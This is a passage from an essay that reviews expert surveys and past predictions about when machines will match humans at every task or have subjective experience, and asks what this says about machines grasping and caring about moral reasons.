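Researchers have surveyed experts about two related events, the arrival of machines that match people at every task and the arrival of machines that feel. Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, asked two versions of a question about the first. Dreksler, Caviola and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective Experience in AI Systems*, asked about the second. By their definition, an AI system has subjective experience if there is one point of view from which it experiences things, whether it perceives them or has feelings such as pleasure and pain. Caviola and Saad (2025), in *Futures with Digital Minds*, asked a smaller group about computers that have subjective experience and can fare well or badly to at least roughly the same degree as a typical person.

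| | Who answered | Event | Central forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grace and colleagues | 1,714 AI researchers, 2023 | Unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers | 50% by 2047 |
| Grace and colleagues | 774 AI researchers, 2023 | Machines could do every occupation better and more cheaply than human workers | 50% by 2116 |
| Dreksler and colleagues | 582 AI researchers, 2024 | An AI system has subjective experience | 25% by 2034, 70% by 2100 |
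| Dreksler and colleagues | 825 US adults, 2024 | The same | 30% by 2034, 60% by 2100 |
| Caviola and Saad | 67 experts, 2025 | A computer has subjective experience and roughly human capacity for welfare | 20% by 2030, 50% by 2050, 65% by 2100 |

The first two rows are a reason to be wary of relying on such forecasts. An occupation is roughly a set of tasks, so the two events are nearly the same, yet the forecasts are almost 70 years apart. Grace and colleagues cannot fully explain the gap. In their survey, researchers who named a year for a 50% chance of the first event put it about 17 years away, while those who gave probabilities for fixed years implied 34.

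"Every task" presumably includes advising the junior nurse, so the first row comes close to a forecast about moral abilities, though not about whether the machine would care. The respondents also had instructions to ignore jobs where being human is itself an advantage, such as serving on a jury.

Dreksler and colleagues also asked researchers and the public how likely it is that AI systems will never have subjective experience. The public's median answer was 25%. The researchers' median was 10%, but their mean was 29%, so some of them must have given very high figures. Those researchers probably differ from their colleagues mainly about the first factor of the two-factor forecast.

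Caviola and Saad's participants gave a median probability of 90% that digital minds are possible in principle and 73% that someone will eventually create one. Dividing one median by the other is inexact, but it suggests that they thought creation about 80% likely if digital minds are possible. Their reasons for doubt included regulation and the risk of a catastrophe happening first. Caviola and Saad warn that they recruited partly through groups that study digital minds, so their sample probably leans towards people who take the idea seriously.

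Philosophers are more divided. In David Bourget and David Chalmers's 2020 PhilPapers survey, about 3% accepted or leaned towards the view that some current AI systems were conscious. For future AI systems, the figure was 39%, while 27% were against and many were undecided. The question had no deadline, so the answers measure something like the first factor alone.

Newer forecasts put human-level AI much earlier. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) found that prediction markets, and models based on growth in computing power, centred on the 2030s. In the AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026*, forecasters from the previous year's survey gave a median of 2030 for AI that is better than humans at every cognitive task. Those forecasters were about right on benchmark scores in 2025, though people who sign up for such surveys may expect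 faster progress than most. According to Leiter Reports' *Do LLMs already have human-level intelligence?* (2026), the philosophers Eddy Chen and David Danks and two colleagues argue that language models already have human-level intelligence, and dismiss the demand for a body as human-centred bias. A commenter on Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?* objected that the demand is often about feedback from the environment, and doesn't require believing that flesh is special.

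No question in these surveys covers whether a machine will grasp moral reasons and care about them. The answers on intelligence and experience can't be combined into a forecast of this, because people disagree about how the two are related. Most members of the public in Dreksler's survey thought an AI would need subjective experience to work as a therapist or a judge, but there was no task on the list for which most of the researchers thought so. Neither group had a settled view on whether AI systems that feel would treat people more morally. Even if a survey included the exact question, respondents who agree with Hills about understanding would be forecasting a different event from those who agree with Sliwa.

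### Predictions that have come due

Skeptics have a poor record of predicting what machines will be unable to do. In 1965 Dreyfus reported how badly computers played chess, and two years later a program beat him. He also held that recognising a spoken sentence is a bodily skill, but telephones now do it. He thought much of intelligence would require an entirely different sort of computer, yet language models run on digital ones. He was right, however, that hand-written rules would not lead to general intelligence, and the field largely gave up on them.

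Landgrebe and Smith (2019) made a prediction that is easier to check. They argued in *There is no Artificial General Intelligence* that, for mathematical reasons, nobody could program a machine to master human dialogue in its full generality. They wrote that human conversation varies as much as human culture, so there could never be enough data to train such a machine. They thought recorded interviews were too stylised to help much and conversations with Siri and Alexa were useless.

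Six years later, *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test* (2025) reported an experiment in which people chatted for five minutes with a person and a machine at the same time. They took GPT-4.5 for the person 73% of the time when it had instructions to play a humanlike character. This does not strictly refute the 2019 paper, because five minutes is short and Landgrebe and Smith had already rejected Turing's own version of the test. But they also described a more practical standard, a machine that can talk about an open-ended range of topics without special effort from the person. Current language models come close to meeting that standard without a new branch of mathematics.

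In 2025 Landgrebe and Smith published a second edition of their book, which applies the same core argument to models such as ChatGPT. If nothing a machine says could count against the argument, we can no longer use it to predict anything about conversation.

Fjelland argued in 2020 that computers cannot handle causes because they cannot intervene in the world. Coding agents now routinely intervene in a modest way when they change a line of code, run the program and see what breaks. He could reply that a program, like a Go board, is an idealised world in which every result is clear. That reply has some force in nursing, where a patient may improve for reasons unrelated to anything the nurse did.

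Skeptics expected far less of AI than it had achieved by 2026, but optimists have often been wrong too. In 1965 Herbert Simon, a founder of AI research, wrote that within twenty years machines would be capable of any work a man can do. They were still far from that in 1985. After IBM's Watson won the quiz show *Jeopardy!* in 2011, the company set out to turn it into a super-doctor. Fjelland reports that the result was a set of assistants for routine tasks.

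The skeptics' failed predictions also concerned results that anybody could check, such as winning a game or keeping up a conversation. Dreyfus's claim about needs and Seth's suspicion about life concern what happens inside a system, and no experiment has yet decided either. So many wrong predictions about abilities are a good reason to distrust the next one, but a much weaker reason to distrust a claim about feeling.

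### What a proof says about pity

AI progress in mathematics has been faster than most researchers expected. In 2023, respondents to the survey by Grace and colleagues expected AI to take more than ten years to solve a long-standing open problem, such as a Millennium Prize problem, without further human input. It was among the few tasks they put that far off. In November 2026 mathematicians had a proof of one of the Millennium Prize problems, the Riemann hypothesis, that AI had helped to produce. Even if people contributed too much for the proof to meet the survey's criterion, the forecast looks far too slow.

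This progress does not automatically carry over to moral judgement, where no computer can check a model's answers as it checks a proof. The MoReBench and first-person video results also suggest that a model can be good at one of the two abilities without being good at the other.

Progress in AI could still help indirectly by speeding up other research. At least half of the researchers surveyed by Grace and colleagues saw a roughly even or better chance that the following argument is broadly correct: once AI does nearly all research, technology will advance more than ten times faster within five years. Faster research would include neuroscience, soft robotics, the study of artificial cells and mathematics. Landgrebe and Smith say that only a revolution in mathematics could overcome the obstacle they describe, and machines have begun to do original mathematics. If the obstacle is a missing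 theory, people or machines may find it before 2126. Faster research will not help if no such theory can exist, but Landgrebe and Smith have not proved that.

All of this concerns the second factor. A proof of the Riemann hypothesis makes it harder for a reader who puts the probability at 50% to insist that a hundred years is too short. For her, the time premise adds little to the skeptic's case, and most of her remaining doubt is about whether anything can substitute for a living body. The proof gives a reader at 5% no reason to think that a machine without a living body could know why it is wrong to frighten a confused old man, or be bothered by doing it.
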